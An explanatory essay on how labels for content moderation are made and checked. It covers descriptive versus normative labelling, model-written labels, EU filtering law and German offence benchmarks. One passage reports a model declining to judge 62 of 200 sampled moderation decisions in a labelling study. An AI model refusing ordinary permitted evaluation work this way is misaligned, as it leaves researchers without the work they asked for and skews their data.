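Toxicity and illegality are different categories, so labels for one are poor labels for the other. Labels can also be a poor guide to whether a rule is broken even when labellers record exactly the facts that the rule mentions. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that used rules such as a building's ban on aggressive-looking dogs. The questions "Does this dog look aggressive?" and "Does this dog break the rule?" got different answers.

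The researchers invented four codes, each with three banned features, and any one feature was enough to break the code:

- An office or school dress code banned high skin exposure, text or pictures on clothing, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy banned high sugar content, a significant amount of fried food, and less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- An apartment building's pet code banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
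- A discussion forum banned threats, obscene language, and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion.

For each code, the researchers took 2,000 photos or comments, mostly from existing datasets, and had 20 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code or being asked whether the item broke a rule. The researchers counted any "yes" as a violation, and this result is the descriptive label. In the normative condition, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. The normative label records their judgment of whether the item broke the code.

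In all four settings, the average share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was higher in the descriptive condition, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. If the direction of the difference on each item is ignored, the average differences range from about 10 to 20 points. Those figures are less informative because two groups of 20 people will often differ by several points on a single photo by chance.

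Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items with a significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. A test at their threshold would flag up to 5% of items even if the wording of the question made no difference, so the 3.5% is not evidence of an effect on particular comments. For comments, the setting closest to content moderation, the evidence is the shift in the average. Significant differences were more common on contentious items, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed with the rest, and appeared in 63% of contentious meals.

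Part of the gap could come from errors accumulating across features. If a labeller wrongly ticks each of three absent features 10% of the time, and the errors are independent, the if-then rule produces a false violation 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. Someone who gives a single overall verdict has fewer chances to make an error. But this can't fully explain the gap, because descriptive labellers were also more likely to report the individual feature in 11 of 12 cases.

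Another possible explanation is that people who had read the code knew more about the situation. The same dress can show a lot of skin for an office but not for a party. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which people answered the factual questions after being told the purpose, for example whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". The answers still differed significantly from the normative ones in all four settings. For meals and dogs, the extra context did not significantly change the descriptive answers. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant difference from about 4% to 10%.

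The difference carried over to models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels and tested them all against held-out normative labels. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly found violations more often. Their loss of accuracy was comparable to the effect of adding 20% to 40% random noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On the comments, switching a small model from descriptive to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on descriptive labels improved accuracy by 2.12%. The results for comments varied considerably between training runs, and some of the comparisons were not statistically significant.

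Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give close cases the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. In *Study*, Zewe's MIT News article about the experiment, Balagopalan says they did not explicitly test why the difference arises. If they are right, a factual label leaves out the burden of proof, because people asked only whether a skirt is short aren't told how to answer in a close case.

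The effect may be larger or smaller in other settings. The rules were invented, and nobody faced a penalty. The researchers chose items that arguably had at least one banned feature, so the samples probably contained more borderline cases than an ordinary stream of posts or photos would. They also left out features that depend on intent or specialist knowledge, though many real norms include such features. The labellers were all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada, and Zewe reports that the researchers wanted to run a similar study with experts such as doctors and lawyers.

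### Opinions, guidelines and agreement

The word "descriptive" has another meaning in research on labelling. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation descriptive when labellers give their own opinions, and prescriptive when they apply one view written down in guidelines. The paper argues that dataset creators should choose one or the other, because vague instructions produce data that neither captures labellers' opinions properly nor applies a policy consistently.

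They illustrated this by having 60 people, in three groups of 20, label 200 Twitter posts. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second had detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition. On average, two members of the first group agreed about a post 73.9% of the time, compared with 93.7% in the group with guidelines and 72.5% in the control group.

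Since most posts got the same answer from most people, some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. With *a* for observed agreement and *c* for the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.78 for the group with guidelines, 0.15 for the control group and 0.20 for the opinion group, where chance agreement works out at about 67%. A one-line definition did not stop people from using their own idea of hatefulness. This was one small experiment on one topic, but the difference is large. An evaluator should ask for the full instructions that labellers received, not just the name of the category.

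High agreement shows that labellers applied the same standard, but that standard may be wrong. If the guidelines define illegal speech too broadly, 20 people who follow them carefully will label the same legal speech as illegal. Guidelines also have gaps, as Hart's ban on vehicles does, and Röttger and colleagues point out that labellers fill these gaps with personal judgment.

Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive in their own sense, because both have labelers judge what a post is like rather than whether it breaks a rule. This distinction is subtle when the guidelines are the platform's policy. The exact wording of the question is a safer guide to what the labels record than the name of the method.

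| Question to the labeller | What the answer records | What it can help test |
|---|---|---|
| "Does this comment contain obscene language?" | One person's reading of a fact | One element of a rule |
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | One person's opinion | How well a system predicts opinions |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with guidelines | One person's use of a written definition | Whether a system applies that definition |
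| "Does this comment break the forum's rules?", with the rules | One person's verdict | Whether a system reaches the verdicts such people reach |

Even when the instructions are good, the finished dataset usually contains only the labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that labellers normally don't record which guideline led them to a label, and proposes storing the guideline alongside it. An evaluator could then check whether a post labelled as hate speech targeted a protected group, as the definition requires, or merely offended someone.

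### Labels written by language models

Language models produce a growing share of labels. In the older method, people label examples according to a policy, and developers train a classifier on those examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes a newer method, in which a platform gives the policy text directly to a language model and asks for a decision. This avoids the gap between descriptive training labels and normative use, but only if the model applies the policy it is given.

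*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested that condition by giving four models the same texts under three separate criteria. One prohibited prominent offensive wording, another harmful intent by the writer, and the third usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B marked it unsafe under both the intent and the instructions criteria.

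The usual benchmark labels, which merge all kinds of harm into one category, hid such failures. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with 90% of the merged labels, but its accuracy was 82% on the wording criterion, 55% on intent and 63% on instructions. When the correct answers for intent and instructions differed on the same text, Gemini got both right 7% of the time and GPT-5.2 17%. A model whose answer to a text didn't depend on the criterion would have scored zero.

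But those reference labels came from a language model too. GPT-4.1 scored each text on six features, such as the amount of procedural detail, and fixed if-then rules turned the scores into verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues found this method unreliable with human labellers, so the labels needed checking. Zhang and colleagues had five people with a background in language research apply the criteria directly to 200 examples. The reference labels matched the group's majority verdict 82% of the time on wording, 84% on intent and 98% on instructions.

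If we treat the majority verdict as *N* and assume that the match rates hold on ToxicChat, the two-error inequality gives a range for Gemini's true error rate on each criterion. On instructions, Gemini disagreed with 37% of the labels and 2% of the labels were wrong, so its true error rate was between 35% and 39%. On wording, it disagreed with 18% of the labels and 18% of the labels were wrong, so its true error rate could have been anything from 0% to 36%. The failure on instructions is therefore well supported, but the disagreement rate on wording is weak evidence of how well the model applied that criterion. The assumption about match rates is rough because the 200 examples came from four datasets and were chosen to include many difficult cases.

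Newer models do well when the rule is clear and the facts are recorded. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compares the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon with a flag that a program computed from logged actions. The verdict and the flag agreed on 96% of 196 decisions, but on only 85% of the decisions that could easily have gone either way. Human checking had not yet been done. Claude Fable 5.1 declined to judge 62 of the 200 sampled decisions, including 43 of the 100 violations. Such refusals can bias a dataset if they leave fewer labelled violations than labelled harmless cases.

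Models' mistakes can lean in one direction. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the smaller model gpt-5-mini matched 86.4% of an existing set of human hate-speech labels. It labelled 748 texts as hateful that people had labelled as not hateful, and 270 as not hateful that people had labelled as hateful. If the human labels are right, a system scored on the model's labels would gain credit for flagging too much. Other set-ups show no such lean. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of 25,974 TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants, and people labelled 21.7% of a subset that way. But similar rates don't show that the individual labels are right. Two sets of labels with those rates could disagree on up to 43.5% of the same comments, if no comment was labelled hostile in both.

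Errors can also distort comparisons between groups without lowering accuracy much. Suppose 20% of posts in each of two dialects break a rule. A model wrongly flags an extra 5% of posts in one dialect and misses violations in 5% of posts in the other. It is 95% accurate in both, but its labels give violation rates of 25% and 15%. Anyone who used those labels to test for equal treatment would find a large difference that does not exist.

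*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model-written labels lead to wrong conclusions of this general kind. The researchers used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with those labels. With the best models they tried, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, and even highly accurate models led to some wrong conclusions. Missed effects were more common than false ones, and the risk was greatest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance. Using just 100 human labels kept false discoveries to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the arithmetic of lopsided errors applies to any imperfect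 labeller.

### Whose judgment counts

A good objection to treating normative labels as the right answers is that the people who supply them can misapply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues score their models against the judgments of Mechanical Turk workers, who can be wrong about whether a comment broke a rule. If the workers were too lenient, the models that looked too harsh may have been correct.

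Part of the finding holds despite this objection. For meals and dogs, the two ways of asking gave violation rates at least 15 points apart, so at least one of them was off by 7.5 points or more, whatever the true rate was. The choice of question therefore matters even if nobody knows which answer is right. Claiming that descriptive labels are too harsh also requires saying who has the authority to decide, and that depends on the norm.

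For a statute, the courts have that authority. A lawyer's label is a prediction of what a court would hold, and even a tribunal's ruling can turn out to be wrong. In the Chaplin case, the Federal Court rejected the tribunal's view of when casual workers earn their pay. *The Official Story of the Law* compares people who rely on experts to learn their community's rules with people who rely on a botanist to tell an elm from a beech. Expert opinion is evidence of what the rule is, so an expert can be mistaken about it.

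Lay people are a weaker source of evidence about statutes because they weigh a rule's wording differently from legal experts. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* reports studies with 5,495 participants in total. Legal experts were more inclined than lay people to set aside their moral view of an act and follow the text, though the strength of the preference for the text varied markedly across 15 field sites. Working conditions matter too. In experiments by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, people gave more weight to a rule's moral purpose when they judged spontaneously and kept closer to its wording when they judged analytically. Labellers who earn more by working faster may therefore read a statute more loosely than a judge would. Participants in the textualism studies kept closer to the literal meaning when they had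 to coordinate with a partner they couldn't talk to, so a project that rewards labellers for matching each other could make them read more literally.

Some language models reproduce lay judgments well. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used cases in which a rule's text and purpose conflict, such as a guide dog or a badly behaved pet monkey in a restaurant that bans dogs to prevent disturbance. Across different instructions and answer scales, the median correlation between the average verdicts of four recent models and those of lay people was 0.91. In a separate test, four older models also tracked people's verdicts on new cases written after their training data ended, which is evidence against memorisation. But the models' answers generally varied less than people's, so 20 answers from one model can't replace answers from 20 people.

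The results for interpreting legal language are less favourable. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, found that slight changes to the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated at best moderately with people's. This is compatible with the finding of Nunes and colleagues, who averaged many answers to simple cases built around a sharp contrast, because an average can be stable when single answers are not. For a statute, even perfect agreement with lay opinion would not be enough, for the same reason that lay labels are not.

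A platform can decide whose verdict on its own rule is final. In one approach, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), policy specialists label a reference set, and the platform uses a language model's measurements only if they stay within set limits of the human results. The paper adds that the majority vote of three human reviewers differs measurably from a single review, so a platform has to specify the review procedure as well as the reviewers.

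Moderators' past decisions are a cheaper source of labels, but they can depart from the written rules. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) studied more than 193,000 decisions a model made when moderating Reddit posts. A second model checked whether each decision could be derived from the written rules, even if another decision could be too. Of the posts that moderators had removed but the first model left up, about 80% could defensibly stay up. In about 6% of cases, the model agreed with the moderator but the rules did not support the decision.

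These figures need some caution, partly because leaving a post up is easier to defend than removing it, since it requires only that no rule clearly forbids the post. The judge of defensibility was also a language model, and the human check covered only 30 cases, on which the model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.66. Still, the study shows that a platform has to choose what to check its system against. Moderators' labels are the right reference for a claim that the system decides as moderators would, but a claim that it follows the published rules has to be checked against the text of those rules, because that is what users have agreed to and can read.

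For an ethical principle, there may be nobody whose verdict is final. No committee can settle for everyone whether a joke is cruel, although a hospital can give its ethics committee the last word on the hospital's own policy. Without a final verdict, labels can still record what the labellers believe, so it matters who the labellers are. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that non-Black labellers are more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that views on the harmfulness of sexually explicit language vary strongly across eight countries. Representing people's beliefs accurately takes dozens or hundreds of people per item, and one study they mention had 641 people but only 15 examples.

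Taking a majority vote would discard much of the information about how people disagree. If 55% of people consider a remark cruel and 45% don't, the label "cruel" hides a nearly even split, and the 45% may belong mostly to one community. Keeping the full distribution lets an evaluator report that a system's answer matches the view of 55% of a named population. Whether that view is correct is a moral question that people have to answer with arguments, since majorities have been wrong about cruelty before.

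## Testing content moderation against the law and the platform's rules

When a platform takes down a post, it may be applying a statute or its own published rules, and an evaluator has to test the removal against each separately. European Union law also limits how platforms may filter posts and gives users rights when they do.

### What European law requires of a filter

The leading case is *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), a copyright judgment by the EU's highest court, the CJEU. A 2019 directive made sharing sites such as YouTube directly liable for infringing uploads. To escape liability, a site must make best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that rights holders have identified, and it must act quickly on complaints. Poland asked the court to annul the scheme, arguing that sites would have to filter uploads and would block lawful ones. The judges agreed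 that large sites would in practice need automatic filters. At the hearing, neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative.

The court upheld the directive because of its safeguards, above all a limit on the filters. The judges repeated an earlier ruling that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and could therefore block lawful communications.

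A filter that compares uploads with a library of protected films detects copying, which is a proxy for infringement. It may find copied scenes almost perfectly, but a copied scene can be lawful in a review or a parody. Quintais (2022) notes in *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* that major platforms admitted, in talks organised by the European Commission, that their tools cannot assess such context.

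The directive requires sites only to make their best efforts against infringing uploads, but they must ensure that lawful uploads are not blocked. The judges added that nobody can require a site to block content that the site could identify as unlawful only through its own independent assessment. Quintais concludes that sites may filter only obvious infringements and their equivalents.

Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe, who advised the court on the case, described how upload filters could protect lawful uses in the CJEU's *Poland v Parliament and Council AG Opinion*, delivered in July 2021. Sites would set their filters to block close copies and let through short extracts and altered works, which they must presume to be lawful. Users could flag an upload as a quotation or parody, and a person would check whether that was reasonably conceivable. Length alone doesn't make a clip a lawful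 quotation, because the user's purpose also matters, so the filter's length threshold only keeps it from blocking doubtful cases. A test set of exact copies and wholly original videos would therefore miss the unclear cases that Hart described, which matter most for speech.

### How many mistakes the law allows

The judges did not define "adequately" with a number. The Advocate General came closest, writing that a negligible number of false positives does not automatically breach the directive, but that sites should not use a tool with a significant false positive rate. The Advocate General also interpreted the directive as treating the blocking of lawful content as worse than letting some illegal content through. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, and the judges endorsed other parts of this one without expressly adopting the passage on error rates. Quintais expects the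 acceptable rate to change with the technology and the market.

Setting a limit would also require choosing which rate to measure. Suppose users upload 1 million videos, of which 10,000 infringe copyright. A filter blocks 9,500 of the infringing videos and 990 lawful ones.

- It wrongly blocks 0.1% of lawful uploads, which sounds negligible.
- Of everything it blocks, 9.4% is lawful.
- If 900 of its mistakes fall on the 1,000 parodies among the uploads, it blocks 90% of parodies.

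The parody figure is the most relevant to the judgment, because the directive requires EU countries to let users upload parodies. An evaluator who saw only the overall rate would not know that the filter blocked almost all of them.

A low error rate may make it lawful to use a filter, but it does not make a wrongful block lawful. The court relied on complaints to deal with those mistakes. Users must be able to complain, a person must review the complaint without undue delay, and users must have access to out-of-court settlement and the courts. Quintais reports that France, Spain and Portugal argued at the hearing that complaints after a block were enough by themselves, and that the judgment rejected this reading. Complaints can also come too late to help. The Advocate General gave the example of a parody about a political scandal, which people generally watch right after the scandal.

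The number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Quintais reports that uploaders disputed 0.5% of the more than 700 million claims made through YouTube's copyright system in the first half of 2021. If a tenth of those claims were wrong, and uploaders disputed one in 20 of the wrong ones and none of the others, the dispute rate would still be 0.5%.

EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that the risk of liability will push platforms towards error-prone filters. But the CJEU's Advocate General argued that respecting users' rights is part of a site's best efforts, so a site that ignores those rights should lose its protection from liability. That can deter over-blocking only if somebody finds the wrongly blocked uploads.

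### Reasons, complaints and automated decisions

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers moderation more broadly, whether a platform applies the law or its own rules. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post must give the user a specific statement of reasons, including the facts behind the decision, the law or platform rule that the post broke, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms may not decide those complaints by automated means alone. Article 15 requires public reports with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The guide *All DSA Articles* notes that micro and small firms are exempt from most of the duties specific to platforms.

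The Act therefore allows software to make the first decision, but no accuracy score can show that a platform has met the duties that follow. A platform could remove 1,000 illegal posts without a mistake and breach Article 17 each time, if it wrote in its notices only that the post "violates our guidelines". To check compliance, someone has to read a sample of notices and compare the stated ground with the post. They also have to trace some complaints to see whether a person really reviewed them.

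Even with an AI assistant, people can label content correctly but justify the label poorly. The Act lets users report illegal content, and their reports have to explain why it is illegal. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated feed based on German criminal law. One assistant suggested a single legal provision with a short rationale. When the suggestion was correct, people decided faster, but their explanations were no better than those of people without help, and sometimes worse. Another assistant set out arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI's output contained errors, people with that assistant chose the right provision more often than people given a single suggestion. The experiment tested users' reports, not platforms' decisions, but it shows why an evaluator should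 score explanations separately from labels.

### Toxic posts and criminal posts

The DeTox dataset contains 10,278 German tweets labelled for general toxicity and for specific offences. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) reports that its toxicity labels outnumber its illegality labels by roughly nine to one, the same ratio as in the invented example of 10,000 posts. If every illegal tweet is also toxic, only about 11% of the tweets flagged by a perfect toxicity classifier would be illegal.

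Von Cossel tested whether language models do better when a program makes them take an offence element by element. In the method, called Rulemapping, a legal expert draws the rule as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The model answers each question separately, with guidance drawn from court decisions and legal commentaries, and the program combines the answers. The test used section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. Its first variant requires all of the following:

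- The post incites hatred, or calls for violent or arbitrary measures.
- It is suited to disturbing the public peace.
- It targets a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, a section of the population, or an individual because they belong to one of these.

One post in the data described "German potatoes", a slang insult for ethnic Germans, as subhuman and said they deserved to be wiped out. Von Cossel reads it as a call for violence against a protected group, but not as a crime under this provision. On that reading, a demographic majority does not face the realistic threat of exclusion that the public-peace element requires. Lawyers could disagree about this, but a post can be labelled toxic without anyone considering the question.

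Two paid lay annotators had answered questions about 15 elements for each of the dataset's 1,000 German posts, and a formula turned their answers into a verdict. The main comparison used the 868 posts on which the two annotators agreed. Von Cossel ran six models in three ways: with Rulemapping, with a detailed prompt that explained the elements and how they fit together, and with a short prompt that only named the offence. Recall is the share of illegal posts that a system finds.

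| Model | Rulemapping: precision / recall | Detailed prompt: precision / recall | Short prompt: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 86% / 89% | 49% / 69% | 35% / 89% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 84% | 34% / 99% | 37% / 91% |
| GPT-o1 | 80% / 82% | 36% / 100% | 34% / 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 48% / 91% | 37% / 93% | 28% / 100% |
| OSS 120B | 75% / 50% | 37% / 94% | 34% / 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 73% / 14% | 29% / 100% | 33% / 97% |

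With prompts alone, the models found nearly all the illegal posts in most cases, but more than half of what they flagged was not illegal under the provision. Adding legal detail to the prompt barely changed precision, except with Mistral Large. Rulemapping roughly doubled precision for the top three models and modestly reduced recall. The paper's headline range comes from those three. The other models did much worse, and GPT-5 mini missed 86% of the illegal posts.

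Recall fell partly because a post is illegal only if it meets all three conditions, so one wrong "no" clears it. If a model recognises each condition in 95% of the posts that meet it, and its errors are independent, it will find only 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the illegal posts. Balagopalan and colleagues found too many violations when they combined answers about separate features, but under their codes any one feature was enough for a violation. Splitting a rule into elements therefore tends to produce more false positives when any one element is enough, and more false negatives when all are required.

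The size of the improvement is uncertain for several reasons. Lay people answered questions about elements, and a formula computed the reference labels from their answers. Rulemapping reaches its verdicts the same way, so part of its advantage may come from this shared structure. A legal expert labelled a subset of 102 posts, on which the best precision fell to 62%. Only nine of those posts were illegal, so each detection changes recall by 11 points. GPT-5 mini found none of the nine. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, a company in Berlin.

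Some of the false positives may have been illegal posts. Most of the models without Rulemapping flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes on a mere mention. Section 130(3) bans Holocaust denial, but the test covered only section 130(1). Von Cossel counts these flags as a failure to stay within the rule, which is correct if the model has to name the right provision. But a post that breaks section 130(3) is still illegal, which matters to a platform deciding whether it may leave the post up. Precision under one provision can therefore understate precision under the law as a whole. To measure the difference, an evaluator would have to check each false positive against the other provisions.

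Von Cossel suggests that models over-flag because their training data contain far more examples of toxicity than of crime. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training data. It is safer to conclude that a prompt that is cheap to run could pick out possible violations, and a system like Rulemapping could narrow them down before an expert looks at them.

A second German benchmark covers insult and defamation, under sections 185 to 187 of the Code. In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) describe their entry in that year's GermEval, a competition for systems that process German text. The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets, of which about 13% were criminally relevant. The labels came from a six-step scheme. The first three steps establish whether the tweet targets someone with a right to honour, whether it is disparaging, and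 whether it makes a factual claim or a value judgment. For value judgments, the other three steps are used to weigh the attack against freedom of expression.

The assessment of factual claims stops at the third step, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim was true, which the tweet doesn't contain. But the competition required a yes or no for every tweet, so the team treated undecided cases as not punishable. Prosecution for these offences also usually requires a request from the victim, which isn't in the tweet either. A system could therefore match every label without being able to distinguish a true accusation from a malicious lie.

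Even on those labels, the results were modest. The best of four openly available models, Gemma-4 26B, found 74% of the criminally relevant tweets with 44.5% precision. On the full set, that means roughly 310 correct flags, 390 false flags and 110 misses. In their best set-ups, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of these tweets. A smaller Gemma model that the team trained on the task reached 70% precision but missed 57%. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that such models can help people decide what to review but should not moderate alone.

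Telling the model what the law requires generally helped. On a combined measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 when the prompt gave only the titles of the offences. It scored 0.72 when the researchers asked about the six legal steps separately and added similar tweets with their labels. Because they made both changes at once, the gain can't be attributed to the legal steps alone. A simple program that copied the label of the most similarly worded tweet scored 0.64, better than most runs of the smaller models. The tweets may be so alike that their vocabulary largely predicts the label, which would not be true on a live platform. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

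### Whether decisions follow the platform's own rules

House rules are often vague enough to support more than one decision. O'Herlihy and Català, who both work for Reddit, designed their study of 193,000 moderation decisions around this problem. The model that audited the decisions placed each one at one of three levels:

1. A decision is robustly defensible if a rule directly and unambiguously authorises it.
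2. It is plausibly defensible if the rules are ambiguous about the case but could reasonably support it.
3. It is indefensible if no rule authorises it, if the post complies with the rule cited against it, or if the reasoning relies on ideas that the rules do not contain.

The first two levels count as defensible. O'Herlihy and Català compared the share of defensible decisions with F1, a common score for agreement with moderators. In a sample of 26,902 decisions that reflected Reddit's ordinary traffic, F1 was 45.7% and the defensible share was 92.3%. In a second sample of 19,899 decisions, which contained extra contested cases, F1 was 54.3% and the defensible share was 87.3%. The researchers call these gaps of 46.6 and 33 percentage points the penalty for measuring agreement instead of compliance with policy.

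Much of that difference comes from comparing two unlike quantities. Let *TP* be the number of posts that both the model and the moderators removed, *FP* the number that only the model removed, and *FN* the number that only the moderators removed. Then

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

The F1 formula leaves out posts that the model and the moderators both left up, whereas the defensible share includes every decision. In the second sample, they disagreed on 6,760 posts, so *FP* + *FN* = 6,760. An F1 of 54.3% implies that they both removed about 4,000 posts and both left up about 9,100. Counting those 9,100 posts gives an agreement rate of 66%, which is about 21 points below the defensible share, while F1 is 33 points below it.

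The study's other figures make it possible to reconstruct where those 21 points come from.

| Second sample | Defensible | Indefensible |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed with the moderator | About 12,000 (60%) | About 1,150 (6%) |
| Model disagreed with the moderator | 5,449 (27%) | 1,311 (7%) |

Of all decisions, 27% were defensible even though the model and the moderator disagreed, and 6% matched the moderator's decision but had no basis in the rules. The defensible share exceeds the agreement rate by the difference between these two figures. Nearly 9% of the decisions on which the model and the moderator agreed were indefensible, so agreement is an imperfect guide to compliance even when it is high.

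The smaller gap still compares a strict test with a lenient one, because the model passes whatever it decides when the rules support either answer. The auditor found that the rules could also have supported the opposite decision in 24.9% of cases in the second sample. Since approvals are easier to defend than removals, it would be useful to compare the model with a system that leaves everything up. If that system also scored about 87%, the model's 87.3% would be no evidence that it had applied the rules well.

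The most serious doubt is about the auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. An appendix describes an analysis of the second sample in which that model both made the decisions and audited them. A model may readily justify its own decisions, and the paper acknowledges that using one model for both roles can inflate its measure of how stable a justification is.

O'Herlihy and Català answer that the auditor has a narrower job than a model that grades quality. It has to cite a rule before it gives a verdict, and it asks only whether the decision follows from the rules. They also offer several pieces of evidence that it isn't merely expressing its own preferences:

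- They argue that an auditor that favoured the first model's decisions would have given them a low defensible share. This seems to be backwards, because such an auditor would give a high share, which is what they found.
- People's ratings in the 30-case human check are real evidence that the auditor ranks cases somewhat as people do. But a lenient auditor could rank cases correctly and still pass too many of them.
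- Cases that the auditor called ambiguous also produced less stable reasoning when the researchers ran it repeatedly. That is a sign of consistency, but both measurements come from the same model.
- The auditor's answers changed when the researchers changed the level of detail in the rules.

The last item comes from the study's best experiment, which used 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit. The community's moderators have written their rules at three levels of detail. The auditor received the same decisions with only the rule headings, then with short descriptions, and then with the full text, including exceptions and examples. The share of ambiguous cases fell from 18.2% to 8.8% and then to 7.4%. Among removals, adding the short descriptions reduced it from 32% to about 10%. This shows that the auditor's judgments depended on the text of the rules, and that a few sentences of explanation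 can resolve many ambiguous removals.

The same experiment also gives a reason to doubt the main score. The defensible share rose only from 97.4% with headings alone to 98.1% with the full rules. O'Herlihy and Català conclude that the decisions were defensible either way, but the result could also mean that the auditor finds a justification for nearly any decision when it has little information. However, in a separate test, their full checking system caught 115 of 123 decisions that they had deliberately reversed.

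Single verdicts on contested posts are less reliable than the averages. The researchers audited 100 contested cases 1,000 times each. In 44 of them, the decision was judged indefensible in between 10% and 90% of the runs, so a single run could easily have produced either verdict. This kind of auditor is better suited to finding communities with unclear rules than to settling a user's appeal.

O'Herlihy and Català propose using it in roughly that way. Software would act alone only in communities where at least 90% of its decisions were defensible and at most 15% of cases were ambiguous, and people would decide the rest. By their estimate, this would cover 78.6% of decisions and cut the indefensible share among the automated ones from 5.66% to 2.72%. Reddit had not deployed the system when they wrote. Like the Advocate General's approach to copyright, the proposal keeps software away from doubtful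 cases, but it sorts whole communities rather than individual uploads.

### Accuracy and legitimacy

Some scholars think measuring correct decisions is the wrong aim. The legal scholar Tao Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that accuracy is an insufficient and misleading measure because it treats easy and hard cases alike. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about hard cases, so a platform can't earn acceptance by matching a set of answers labeled correct. Huang thinks the important things in those cases are that the platform justifies its decisions and lets users take part. Others add consistency, since users can only follow rules that a platform applies the same way from day to day.

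A case before the Oversight Board, the body that Meta set up to review its moderation, illustrates the appeal of this view. In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer symptoms. Some of its photographs showed uncovered nipples, and an automated system removed the post under the rule on nudity. The system had detected the nipples correctly, but the rule expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. After the Board selected the case, Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still ruled in January 2021 that the removal had broken the company's own rules, and it criticised the lack of proper human oversight.

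The Board recommended that the company tell users when automation has removed their posts and let them appeal to a person in some cases. It also recommended regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals, to find and reverse mistakes. An audit can show how many cancer campaigns the same system has taken down beyond the one a user appeals.

The best reply to the legitimacy view is that platforms make so many decisions that mistakes are inevitable, so they have to choose which kinds of mistake to risk. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues this in *Governing Online Speech* (2021). The Advocate General noted that users post several hundred thousand videos on YouTube every day. If they posted 300,000 a day, nearly all of them lawful, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of the lawful ones would block nearly 300 lawful videos daily. Human reviewers would make mistakes too. Somebody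 has to set the threshold, and without estimates of error rates they would be choosing between blocked speech and missed violations without knowing how much of each to expect.

Procedure also can't easily replace accuracy, even by its own standards. A filter can be consistent while wrongly removing every parody, and explaining a wrong decision clearly doesn't make it right. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment in which American Facebook users rated decisions they believed had come from contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They saw expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. The experiment measured perceived legitimacy, not whether a process respects users' rights.

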